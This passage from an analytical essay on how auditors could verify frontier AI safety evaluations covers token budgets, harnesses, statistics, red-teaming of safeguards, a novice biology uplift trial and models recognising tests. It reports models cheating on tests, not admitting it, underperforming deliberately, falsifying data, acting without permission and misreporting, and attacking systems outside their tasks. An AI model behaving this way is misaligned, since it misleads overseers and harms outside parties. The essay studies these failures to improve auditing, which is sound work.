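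However, the paper prefers that the board start with principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, rather than detailed procedures. Rules that the board could adapt to individual cases would support these principles by setting a minimum. The paper's concern is that if a rule names a particular method, companies will use it, auditors will confirm that they did, and neither will look for a better one. The paper therefore supports continual revision more strongly than it supports writing methods first.

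A permanent board could still be slow. The American accountants' Auditing Standards Board is permanent, and its latest attestation proposals will take more than three years from first draft to taking effect. Manheim and colleagues themselves point out that standards have not kept up with digital securities, even though NIST routinely updates its cryptography standards. They see this as a reason to make boards more agile, but it may also mean that some technologies change too fast for any board. Advice on individual cases would probably be the fastest part of their plan, since a board can answer an auditor's question without revising a whole standard.

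They also warn against waiting for proof that people are abusing a model in some way before testing for that abuse. This is a problem for anyone who writes procedures only after evaluators have gained experience. Evaluators have the least experience with the newest dangers, so guidance on them would tend to come last.

### The pull of what is easy to automate

If automated tests have a published guide and other tests do not, auditors have good reasons to prefer the automated ones. They are cheaper, an inspector can check them against the guide, and the company can advertise that its audit followed international best practice. The invented company's auditor might run three excellent automated tests and never attack the filters.

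The Network similarly warns that evaluators who have decided to automate grading tend to choose things that a machine can easily score, and may end up measuring a convenient substitute for what they care about. It therefore asks evaluators to decide deliberately, when designing a test, whether to automate grading, and to compare the machine's scores with human judgements on a representative sample. This comparison can show whether the machine grades accurately, but not whether the test measures what the evaluators care about.

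The recent benchmark DualChem shows how easily a test of models can be substituted for a human trial. Scale AI developed it with NIST's AI centre, and it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale's research lead told FedScoop, for *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. About 30 frontier models generally answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. These scores measure the models' answers but don't measure what a novice could do with them, so an auditor could not use DualChem in place of a human trial. The benchmark is still useful, partly because its developers kept the questions private so that models could not train on them.

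Compliance staff know a version of this problem from other fields. A contributor to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade site, warns that an organisation can become very good at proving it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. That could happen under any established framework, including ISAE 3000. Writing methods one at a time increases the danger, because for some years only some risks will have an established framework.

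The Network's answer is to combine methods. It suggests using automated tests as a baseline or a screening tool, together with human review and other kinds of evaluation. (It calls this a "layered" approach, but means several kinds of test, not a layered standard.)

Some invented figures show why a quiz might work well as a screen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model would give novices meaningful help. Suppose also that 95% of models that would help them score highly on the quiz, but so do 60% of those that would not, because they know the biology but cannot talk a novice through the practical work. A low score would then reduce the chance of meaningful help to about 3%, while a high score would raise it only to about 28%. The auditor might reasonably skip the trial after a low score from a well-run quiz, but would still need it after a high score. As models improve and nearly all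 of them score highly, the quiz will rule out fewer of them.

The Network only recommends combining methods, and a guide to one method is a poor place to require the use of others. NIST plans for its general framework to discuss which objectives suit testing and which need other methods, but the framework is still only an outline. Until something like it exists, auditors could rely on ISAE 3000, which already requires evidence to be appropriate as well as sufficient. An auditor who applied that rule could not accept three quizzes as evidence that the filters work, however closely each quiz followed the guide. Writing procedures method by method is therefore much safer if auditors already work under a general standard.

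## Whether capability tests need their own rules on evidence and reporting

Suppose the invented company's dangerous task is breaking into a power company's control network, and its model failed at a simulated version in all 200 attempts, each stopped after 10 million tokens. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate at that budget is at most about 1.5% at 95% confidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the company's simulation is as demanding, another 2,000 attempts at 10 million tokens would also fail, and they wouldn't show whether the model could succeed with a larger budget.

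ISAE 3000 requires evidence to be appropriate as well as sufficient, so an auditor who knew about token budgets could reject this result under the general standard. Someone who shares Brown's view might expect a competent auditor to know about them, but much of what evaluators know about such errors is less than a year old, and evaluators themselves have made some of these errors.

### Matching the test to the claim

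In the playbook it published in May, OpenAI ties the setup of a test to the claim that the evaluator wants to support.

| Claim | Harness and budget | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: the model can do a certain kind of task when the setup brings out its best | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, any guidance on elicitation, the tokens, time and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
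| Controlled comparison: one model does better than another under the same conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | The shared setup, how efficiently each model used its tokens, and known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack for that attacker | The behaviour tested, the state of the safeguards, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |

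A good test for one of these claims can be a bad test for another. Suppose the invented company's model solves 45% of a set of cyber tasks in a plain shared harness, a rival's model solves 40%, and the company's model solves 70% in a harness built for it. An insurer who wants to know which model is more capable under equal conditions should compare the 45% with the 40%, while one who wants to know what a skilled attacker could do with the company's model needs the 70%. A general rule that evidence must be relevant helps, but an auditor still has to know that the harness can change a score this much.

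OpenAI has an interest in how these evaluators test its models. Much of its advice works against that interest, because strong elicitation makes a model look more dangerous, but other parts deserve more caution. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own product, and gives them guidance on getting the best performance. Both help an evaluator who would otherwise use a poor harness, but an auditor who relied on them alone might find only the abilities OpenAI already knew how to bring out. OpenAI also makes its reporting list subject to security and confidentiality concerns, without specifying who decides what to withhold.

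Its list doesn't cover the company's power over the report, either. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood that this review was only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. General rules on independence would address this problem better than rules about harnesses would.

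### How the budget changes the answer

AISI ran frontier models with small and large token budgets on tests of cyber skills, programming, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on programming tasks by about 25%.

Such percentages, like the earlier gain of up to 59% in a simulated attack, are ambiguous on their own. A 25% improvement on a score of 40% could mean a new score of 50% or 65%, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. An audit report should give the scores at both budgets.

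More tokens don't always help. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is fine if it hardly changes with spending, but that the metric has to account for spending if the score keeps rising.

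A fixed token budget also distorts results by cutting off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. The longest tasks are often the ones that matter most to an auditor of dangerous capabilities.

The effect is clear in estimates of a model's time horizon, such as METR's, which measure how long a task the model can complete at a given success rate. AISI uses an 80% success rate for its cyber tasks. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14, and the estimate for another recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The gap between them grew from roughly 80 minutes to 10 hours, so even a comparison at equal budgets depends on the budget chosen. Progress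 over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget. A company that kept last year's budget to make its scores comparable would understate how much its new model had improved.

A standard could require evaluators either to raise the token budget until the score levels off or to describe the result as a lower bound. The standard would then not need to specify a number of tokens. AISI is working on something similar, which it calls "minimum informative budgets".

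Such a rule could mislead evaluators when a task is all or nothing. A model might score zero at 10 million and 20 million tokens, then succeed at 30 million. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million would think the score had levelled off. Counting partial progress helps. AISI divides The Last Ones into 32 steps, so evaluators can see that a model is still improving if it gets further with each increase in budget.

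The harness can matter as much as the budget. OpenAI cites a benchmark on which switching to Anthropic's Claude Code changed both the score and the cost of getting it. METR uses a small set of harnesses for comparisons over time. When it expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models under the new setup. An auditor comparing the invented company's latest score with an old one should ask whether the company also retested after changing its setup.

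### Successes that should not count

METR's main capability measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes how METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Discounting reward hacking had already roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, and reward hacking then made the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unusable.

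| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

In one task, the model revealed the hidden tests by putting code in its draft submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

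For a smaller example, suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator leaves those eight tasks out. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of them honestly. Counting them as successes rewards the wrong skill. Leaving them out wastes data, and METR was left with none for several of its most informative long tasks. All three figures come from the same 20 attempts, so an auditor can't choose between them using a rule about the amount of evidence.

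METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but an auditor who used the conclusion would have to notice that it depends partly on the developer's evidence.

Models cheat on AISI's cyber tests as well as on METR's tasks. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used a language model to search the records of its cyber tests for rule-breaking. Every model it checked had tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems that were not the target. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

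These figures count cheating attempts, whether or not they worked. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, none of the successes in those results came from cheating. But the automated monitor misses some attempts. If it caught four out of five, it would have missed about 17 runs beyond the 67 it flagged for GPT-5.4. A report that gives a cheating rate should therefore also estimate how many attempts the monitor misses.

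Auditors can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Auditors therefore need to see the instructions as well as the transcripts.

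### Contaminated and broken tasks

A model can also get credit for an answer it has already seen, which evaluators call contamination. A broken task can instead deny the model credit it deserves, for example because the answer key is wrong or a necessary file is missing.

Suppose the invented company's model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly in a quiz about pathogens, a score of 70%. If it had seen 40 of the questions in training and got all of those right, it answered only 100 of the other 160 correctly, or about 63%. If instead 20 questions had wrong answer keys, and the model got no credit for them, it answered 140 of the 180 valid questions correctly, or about 78%. With both faults, the corrected score would be 100 out of 140, or about 71%. The errors would nearly cancel out, and nobody could tell from the total that 60 questions were useless. Running the quiz again wouldn't reveal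 either fault.

OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it attempts the task. Keeping tasks private makes contamination less likely but also prevents outsiders from spotting broken ones, so the auditor should be able to inspect them. A model that refuses 30 of the 200 questions may still know the answers, and OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many results were affected by refusals.

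Tests of agents can go wrong in more ways because they depend on many pieces of software, as AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out. A broken task can even lead a model to cheat. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. It did no damage, but an evaluator who looked only at the score would have recorded an ordinary failure.

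Internet access creates a similar difficulty. A real attacker would have it, so a test without it may understate what the model can do. But a model with access can look up answers and harm people outside the test. In July, AISI ran a cyber test with the internet on and the developers' cyber filters off to make it more realistic. AISI later disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. Tests that try hard to elicit a model's capabilities therefore need strong containment, which a general rule about evidence would not cover.

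### Sampling error and reliability

Even a 200-question quiz with no broken or contaminated questions gives an uncertain result. If the questions are independent, a score of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 64% to 76%.

Now suppose the quiz consists of 40 descriptions of laboratory experiments with five questions about each. Whether a model understands an experiment tends to affect several of its answers about it, so those answers are correlated. If the correlation between answers in the same group is 0.5, the variance of the score increases by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. The 200 questions then carry about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 59% to 81%.

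The difference could change an auditor's conclusion. If the company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can score 80%, the narrower interval suggests this model is below the limit, but the wider one doesn't rule out 80%. The International Network tells evaluators to report intervals and use varied questions, but an evaluator could follow that advice and still publish the narrower interval. An auditing procedure should require evaluators to account for groups of related questions.

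For agents, the number of attempts matters too. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI ran several older models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but five times with up to 100 million, so it had the least data at the token budgets where those models did best.

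Evaluators also summarise repeated attempts in different ways. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives an average success rate of 59% for one set of tests. For another, it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. A model with only a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt would also solve about 20 of the 22 at least once if it had ten attempts at each, so a reader could easily overestimate the model's reliability from the second figure.

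Time horizons can mislead in the same way, because METR's usual figure is for a 50% success rate and AISI's is for 80%. Suppose each doubling of a task's length halves a model's odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have odds of 1 to 1 at that length, 2 to 1 at 4 hours and 4 to 1 (an 80% success rate) at 2 hours. The same model could therefore have a time horizon of 8 hours in one report and 2 hours in another.

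### What a reader needs to know about Zero Energy

AISI's most recent cyber result shows how much the conditions of a test can matter. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and expected no public model to solve it in 2026. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

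The models started without passwords on a machine connected to the network and had to recover an encoded form of an administrator's password for the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

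Reporting the interrupted run is useful because evaluators could otherwise shift a result in either direction by deciding afterwards which runs to count. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. Eleven in 11 imply at least 76%, but if the interrupted run had been a failure, 11 in 12 would imply only at least 66%.

The token budget matters even more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, or about $2.30 per million tokens. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At the same price per token, that run would have used about 22 million tokens. A limit of 10 million would therefore probably have turned the 12 successes into failures.

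AISI disclosed many other conditions, and they affect the result in different directions.

| Condition | How it bears on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The result concerns the models' underlying ability, not what the public versions would do |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start | They skipped the work of first breaking into the outer machines |
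| Automated protection was running, but no security team or AI defender responded | The test can't show whether the models could evade people who were looking for them |
| One Windows protection for passwords was off, and security updates predated September 2026 | A fully protected and updated network might be harder to attack |
| The internet was off and no human helped | A real attacker could have more help than the models did |
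| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | It differs from most companies' networks, in ways that could make an attack easier or harder |

AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they showed, and better harnesses or larger budgets might well improve the results. But because of the router error, the test may overstate how well the models can break into such a network from outside. An audit report that simply called the result "a lower bound on cyber capability" would hide this. The report should instead name the ability tested, which here is attacking a network from a position with some access to its internal systems.

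More runs would not have helped with the router error, because all 23 successes began from the same flawed position. Those successes are strong evidence about this network but much weaker evidence about others. Diario TI notes that AISI's own review missed the error. The institute is among the most experienced evaluators of these models, so competence is not enough to prevent such mistakes. A written procedure might not have prevented this one either, unless it required someone to check before the first run which systems the model could reach. The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

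Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly finds. That second judgement depends on knowledge of British companies that running Zero Energy cannot provide.

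### What a capability procedure should add

Under ISAE 3000, a good auditor could already ask about budgets, cheating or starting positions, and the guidance that Brown wants could include all of these questions. The argument for making them compulsory is that several shortcuts, such as a low token budget or a weak harness, are cheap for the company and make its model look safer.

In tests like this one, cost is a weak reason for a low budget. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their lowest level of audit costs $300,000 or more. Building a realistic test and reading the transcripts cost far more than the runs, which is a reason to let auditors check a sample of transcripts that includes the results on which the conclusion most depends.

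The procedure should not prescribe particular tasks or token counts. It should tell auditors what to establish and evaluators what to disclose. General principles already call for relevant evidence, competent people and honest reporting. For capability tests, a specialised procedure should also require:

- **Claim:** a statement, written before testing, of whether the result is meant to show the model's best performance or to compare it with another model.
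- **Budget:** results at several budgets, with partial progress where possible. If performance is still rising at the largest one, the report must call the result a lower bound and specify the ability it applies to.
- **Harness:** a description of the harness and why it suits the claim. For claims about best performance, the auditor should be free to go beyond the company's recommended setup.
- **Cheating:** a review of transcripts, the rules given to the model, the monitor's estimated miss rate, and the score with cheating counted as failure, counted as success and left out.
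- **Task quality:** proof that each task is solvable in the environment the model will use, checks for contamination, and the number of tasks removed and why.
- **Underperformance:** the number of refusals, and any signs that the model recognised the test or held back.
- **Uncertainty:** intervals that allow for related questions, the number of attempts at each budget, and both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once.
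- **Incomplete runs:** every run that the evaluator started, including those it stopped or excluded.
- **Conditions:** the exact version of the model, its safeguards, starting access and internet access, any defenders, and whether each condition makes the task easier or harder than the real one.
- **Containment:** a check before the first run of what the model can reach, and a plan for stopping it if it acts outside the test.

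## Whether safeguard tests, human trials and behaviour tests need different rules again

Many of the requirements for capability tests, such as counting every run and allowing for uncertainty, would suit any kind of test. But the evidence for the invented company's claim also includes an attack on its filters and a trial with novices, and an auditor may want to know whether the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. An evaluator could follow all the rules for capability tests in this other work and still mislead the insurer.

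### When nobody gets past the filters

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from the company's model, and every attempt fails. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%, the auditor can be 95% confident that attempts like these succeed no more than about 1% of the time.

How useful the result is to the insurer depends on what "like these" covers. If the testers were students who copied known tricks from internet forums, the insurer learns almost nothing about what an expert could do in a month. Even a 1% success rate may be too high, since someone who made 100 attempts at that rate would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

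Attempts are also rarely independent, because testers tend to think of a few ideas and try many versions of each. If testers tried 30 versions of each of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea worked or failed together, the auditor would have only ten independent observations. As many as 26% of such ideas could then still work.

A single success, on the other hand, refutes the claim that the safeguards hold against that kind of attacker, however many other people try and fail. OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report published with a model) that AISI's experts took six hours to develop an attack that defeated the model's cyber safeguards.

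Even a successful attack is conclusive only about the version that the experts attacked. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the verified serious attacks from a separate set of outside tests. That is good evidence that the company fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but it doesn't show how long the same experts would need to find another. An auditing procedure should therefore give the people who found a breach about as much time with the repaired version as they had with the original.

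Testers can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. An answer that gets past the filters may be wrong or useless, so someone with the right expertise has to judge whether it would help an attacker. OpenAI warns in its playbook that testers with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. If a company claims only that its safeguards stop amateurs, a breach by ten specialists after a month doesn't refute the claim.

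Most companies also use several safeguards at once. When experts attacked GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, they got the model to misbehave, but a separate classifier detected the important attacks. OpenAI may also suspend accounts that its monitors flag. A tester whose account is exempt from suspension could make 300 attempts, while a criminal might lose access after 20, although a persistent criminal could open more accounts.

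OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some results by the number of attempts an attacker gets, and counts the model as successful at n attempts only if it resists all n. This is much more useful than an average. In a different test, of malicious instructions hidden in other people's content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If attacks were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

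Half the prompts in another of OpenAI's tests came from an attacking model that the company had not used to generate training data. This helps to show that Astra has not merely learned to resist familiar attacks. The comparison with older models is less useful, because the attackers wrote the prompts specifically to break those models. Nor can an auditor assume that each new model is at least as robust as the last. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it saw jailbreak resistance get worse in its next models and adjusted what they refuse. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.)

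An insurer can interpret a safeguard test only if the report describes the attackers' skill, hours and budget, what they knew about the defences, and how many distinct approaches they tried. The report should also specify which safeguards were on, what counted as a breach, and whether the attackers tested the version that customers will use. The successful techniques should normally go only to the company and the auditor, since publishing them would help other attackers.

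### A trial with 153 novices

A safeguard test can show that a model gives a dangerous answer, but not that a novice could use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

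Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which very few people in either group did.

| | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |
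| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for significance |

People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcomes they registered in advance.

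The trial was too small to show that AI makes no difference. With 76 people in each group and a 5% success rate without AI, a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the rate to about 20%. The actual rate without AI was 6.6%, so AI would have had to raise it to 22% or 23%. The researchers calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, they would have needed about 435 people in each group.

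If the invented company had got these results, an auditor could not confirm that the model adds at most five percentage points, because the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to +7 points. A company that wanted a reassuring result could choose a task so hard that almost nobody completes it, and then truthfully report no significant difference.

Hong and colleagues had no such plan. They expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while a survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The errors in these forecasts also cast doubt on a cheaper substitute for trials. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes asking biology experts to try its models and score how much the models would help an expert or a novice. Such experts may notice advice a novice could follow, but the forecasts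 suggest they could badly misjudge how often novices would succeed.

A rule designed for ordinary research could make this problem worse. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, offer 33 guidelines for such trials, and set a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about cause and effect. This is sensible if the worry is that researchers will report effects that do not exist, but a company that claims its model gives no meaningful help benefits when researchers miss a real effect. With 76 people in each group and a baseline success rate of 5%, researchers could reliably detect a rise to about 20% under the usual threshold, but only a rise to about 26% or more under the stricter one. Kelly and colleagues also ask researchers to report effect sizes with intervals, which would let an auditor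 check that the whole interval lies below the company's limit.

### Why models change faster than trials finish

The models available to participants changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Four new frontier models launched in those eight weeks, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people who ran the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

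A model can also change without a new name. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift trials. One said that what seemed to be the same model had begun to refuse many more requests, and that researchers might not notice such a change during a three-month study. Of the nine difficulties the interviewees described, Paskov and colleagues judged only this one to have little or no precedent in other kinds of trial.

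People's skill with AI also changes over time. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might do much better after six months of learning to use AI. A trial before release therefore measures what people can do with a model at that time, but the insurer wants to know what they might do with it over the next year or two.

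The comparison group is also hard to keep constant. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, and four people in the internet-only group still admitted to using AI occasionally. A company could argue that the fair comparison is with last year's model, since people already have it. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by four points over the previous one. Every trial would meet the five-point limit, but after five releases the rate would have risen by 20 points. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. A procedure for trials should require a fixed comparison as well as an up-to-date one.

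The METR post suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model costs relatively little. But if a company releases a model before the next trial, it must be able to tighten the safeguards later, which it can't do if it has published the model's weights.

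Hong and colleagues left useful evidence for an auditor who cannot repeat the trial. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial ended but before they learned who was in which group. An auditor could check that order from the dates on the records.

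The choice of whom to count can also change a conclusion. Hong and colleagues counted 25 people as non-completers because they left early or missed too many sessions, but kept them in the main analysis. Among only those who attended almost every session, 79.7% succeeded in cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference. The auditor needs to know which analysis the researchers chose before they saw the results.

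Kelly and colleagues propose levels of openness that would help, in which researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data and code, and then let an outsider verify that the code reproduces the results and that the registered plan predates the data. For gpt-oss, a model with published weights, OpenAI had outsiders review its costly experiments on misuse, which were impractical to repeat, and it changed some of its methods in response.

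Published reports of trials are often too thin for any of this. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees could not tell from AI companies' reports whether participants had worked for a day or a week. At a minimum, a report should give the following:

- the participants' experience, how the researchers recruited them and how many dropped out
- the training and time they had, and what the comparison group could use
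- every model version, with the dates of any changes and the state of the safeguards
- the outcomes and analyses registered in advance, and any later changes
- success rates in both groups, the interval for the difference, and the smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect
- the parts of the real task that the trial left out

The last item matters because participants in Hong and colleagues' trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. A much larger trial of the same tasks would still not show whether participants could do these things.

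### When a model may know it is being tested

The invented company might also want to claim that its model does not hide its abilities from testers. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this, the model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly despite having a reason to score below 50%. This looked like an improvement on GPT-5, an earlier model that had deliberately underperformed in some tests to avoid losing abilities, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

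But GPT-5.5 had shown signs of recognising the test in 52% of those samples. At least 99% of the answers in the other 48% must have been right, since only 0.4% of all the answers were wrong. An auditor could treat this as strong evidence only if the model always wrote down any suspicion that it was being tested.

Newer models make that shortcut less safe. When OpenAI told models to change how they wrote out their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Transformer notes that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did, so it may recognise tests more often than the measured rates suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of recognising tests, according to the passages of OpenAI's report that thezvi quotes.

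Apollo's results for GPT-6 Astra show why running more tests may not help. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% interval for Astra's rate is very narrow, from about 0.1% to 0.3%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo, which had only three days to test the model, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

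Bad behaviour in a test is hard to interpret too. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model attacked software projects outside the challenge. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports from AISI's work that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, a figure that presumably refers to a different set of runs or a different definition.

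Each of these percentages applies to a particular scenario, so none is an overall rate at which Astra exceeds its instructions, and a company could choose the most flattering one. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions. It warns that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss the attacks just because Astra may have thought the environment was simulated.

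A company can still act on a bad result without knowing exactly what caused it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release after internal tests showed that the model sometimes went ahead without permission and misreported what it had done. A good result is much weaker support for a release, because the model may have behaved well only for the test.

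Building tests from real work can reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its internal use of Codex and had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 runs (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios, though the rate in the original work was 0.76%.

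An outside auditor could not easily copy this approach. If the true rate of serious misbehaviour were 0.063%, an auditor with 500 runs would see none about 73% of the time. The auditor would also need the company's private records of real work. For behaviour tests, the auditor may therefore have to check how the company selected the tasks and how many cases its monitor missed. Access to the model's written reasoning also matters. Apollo could not see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5.

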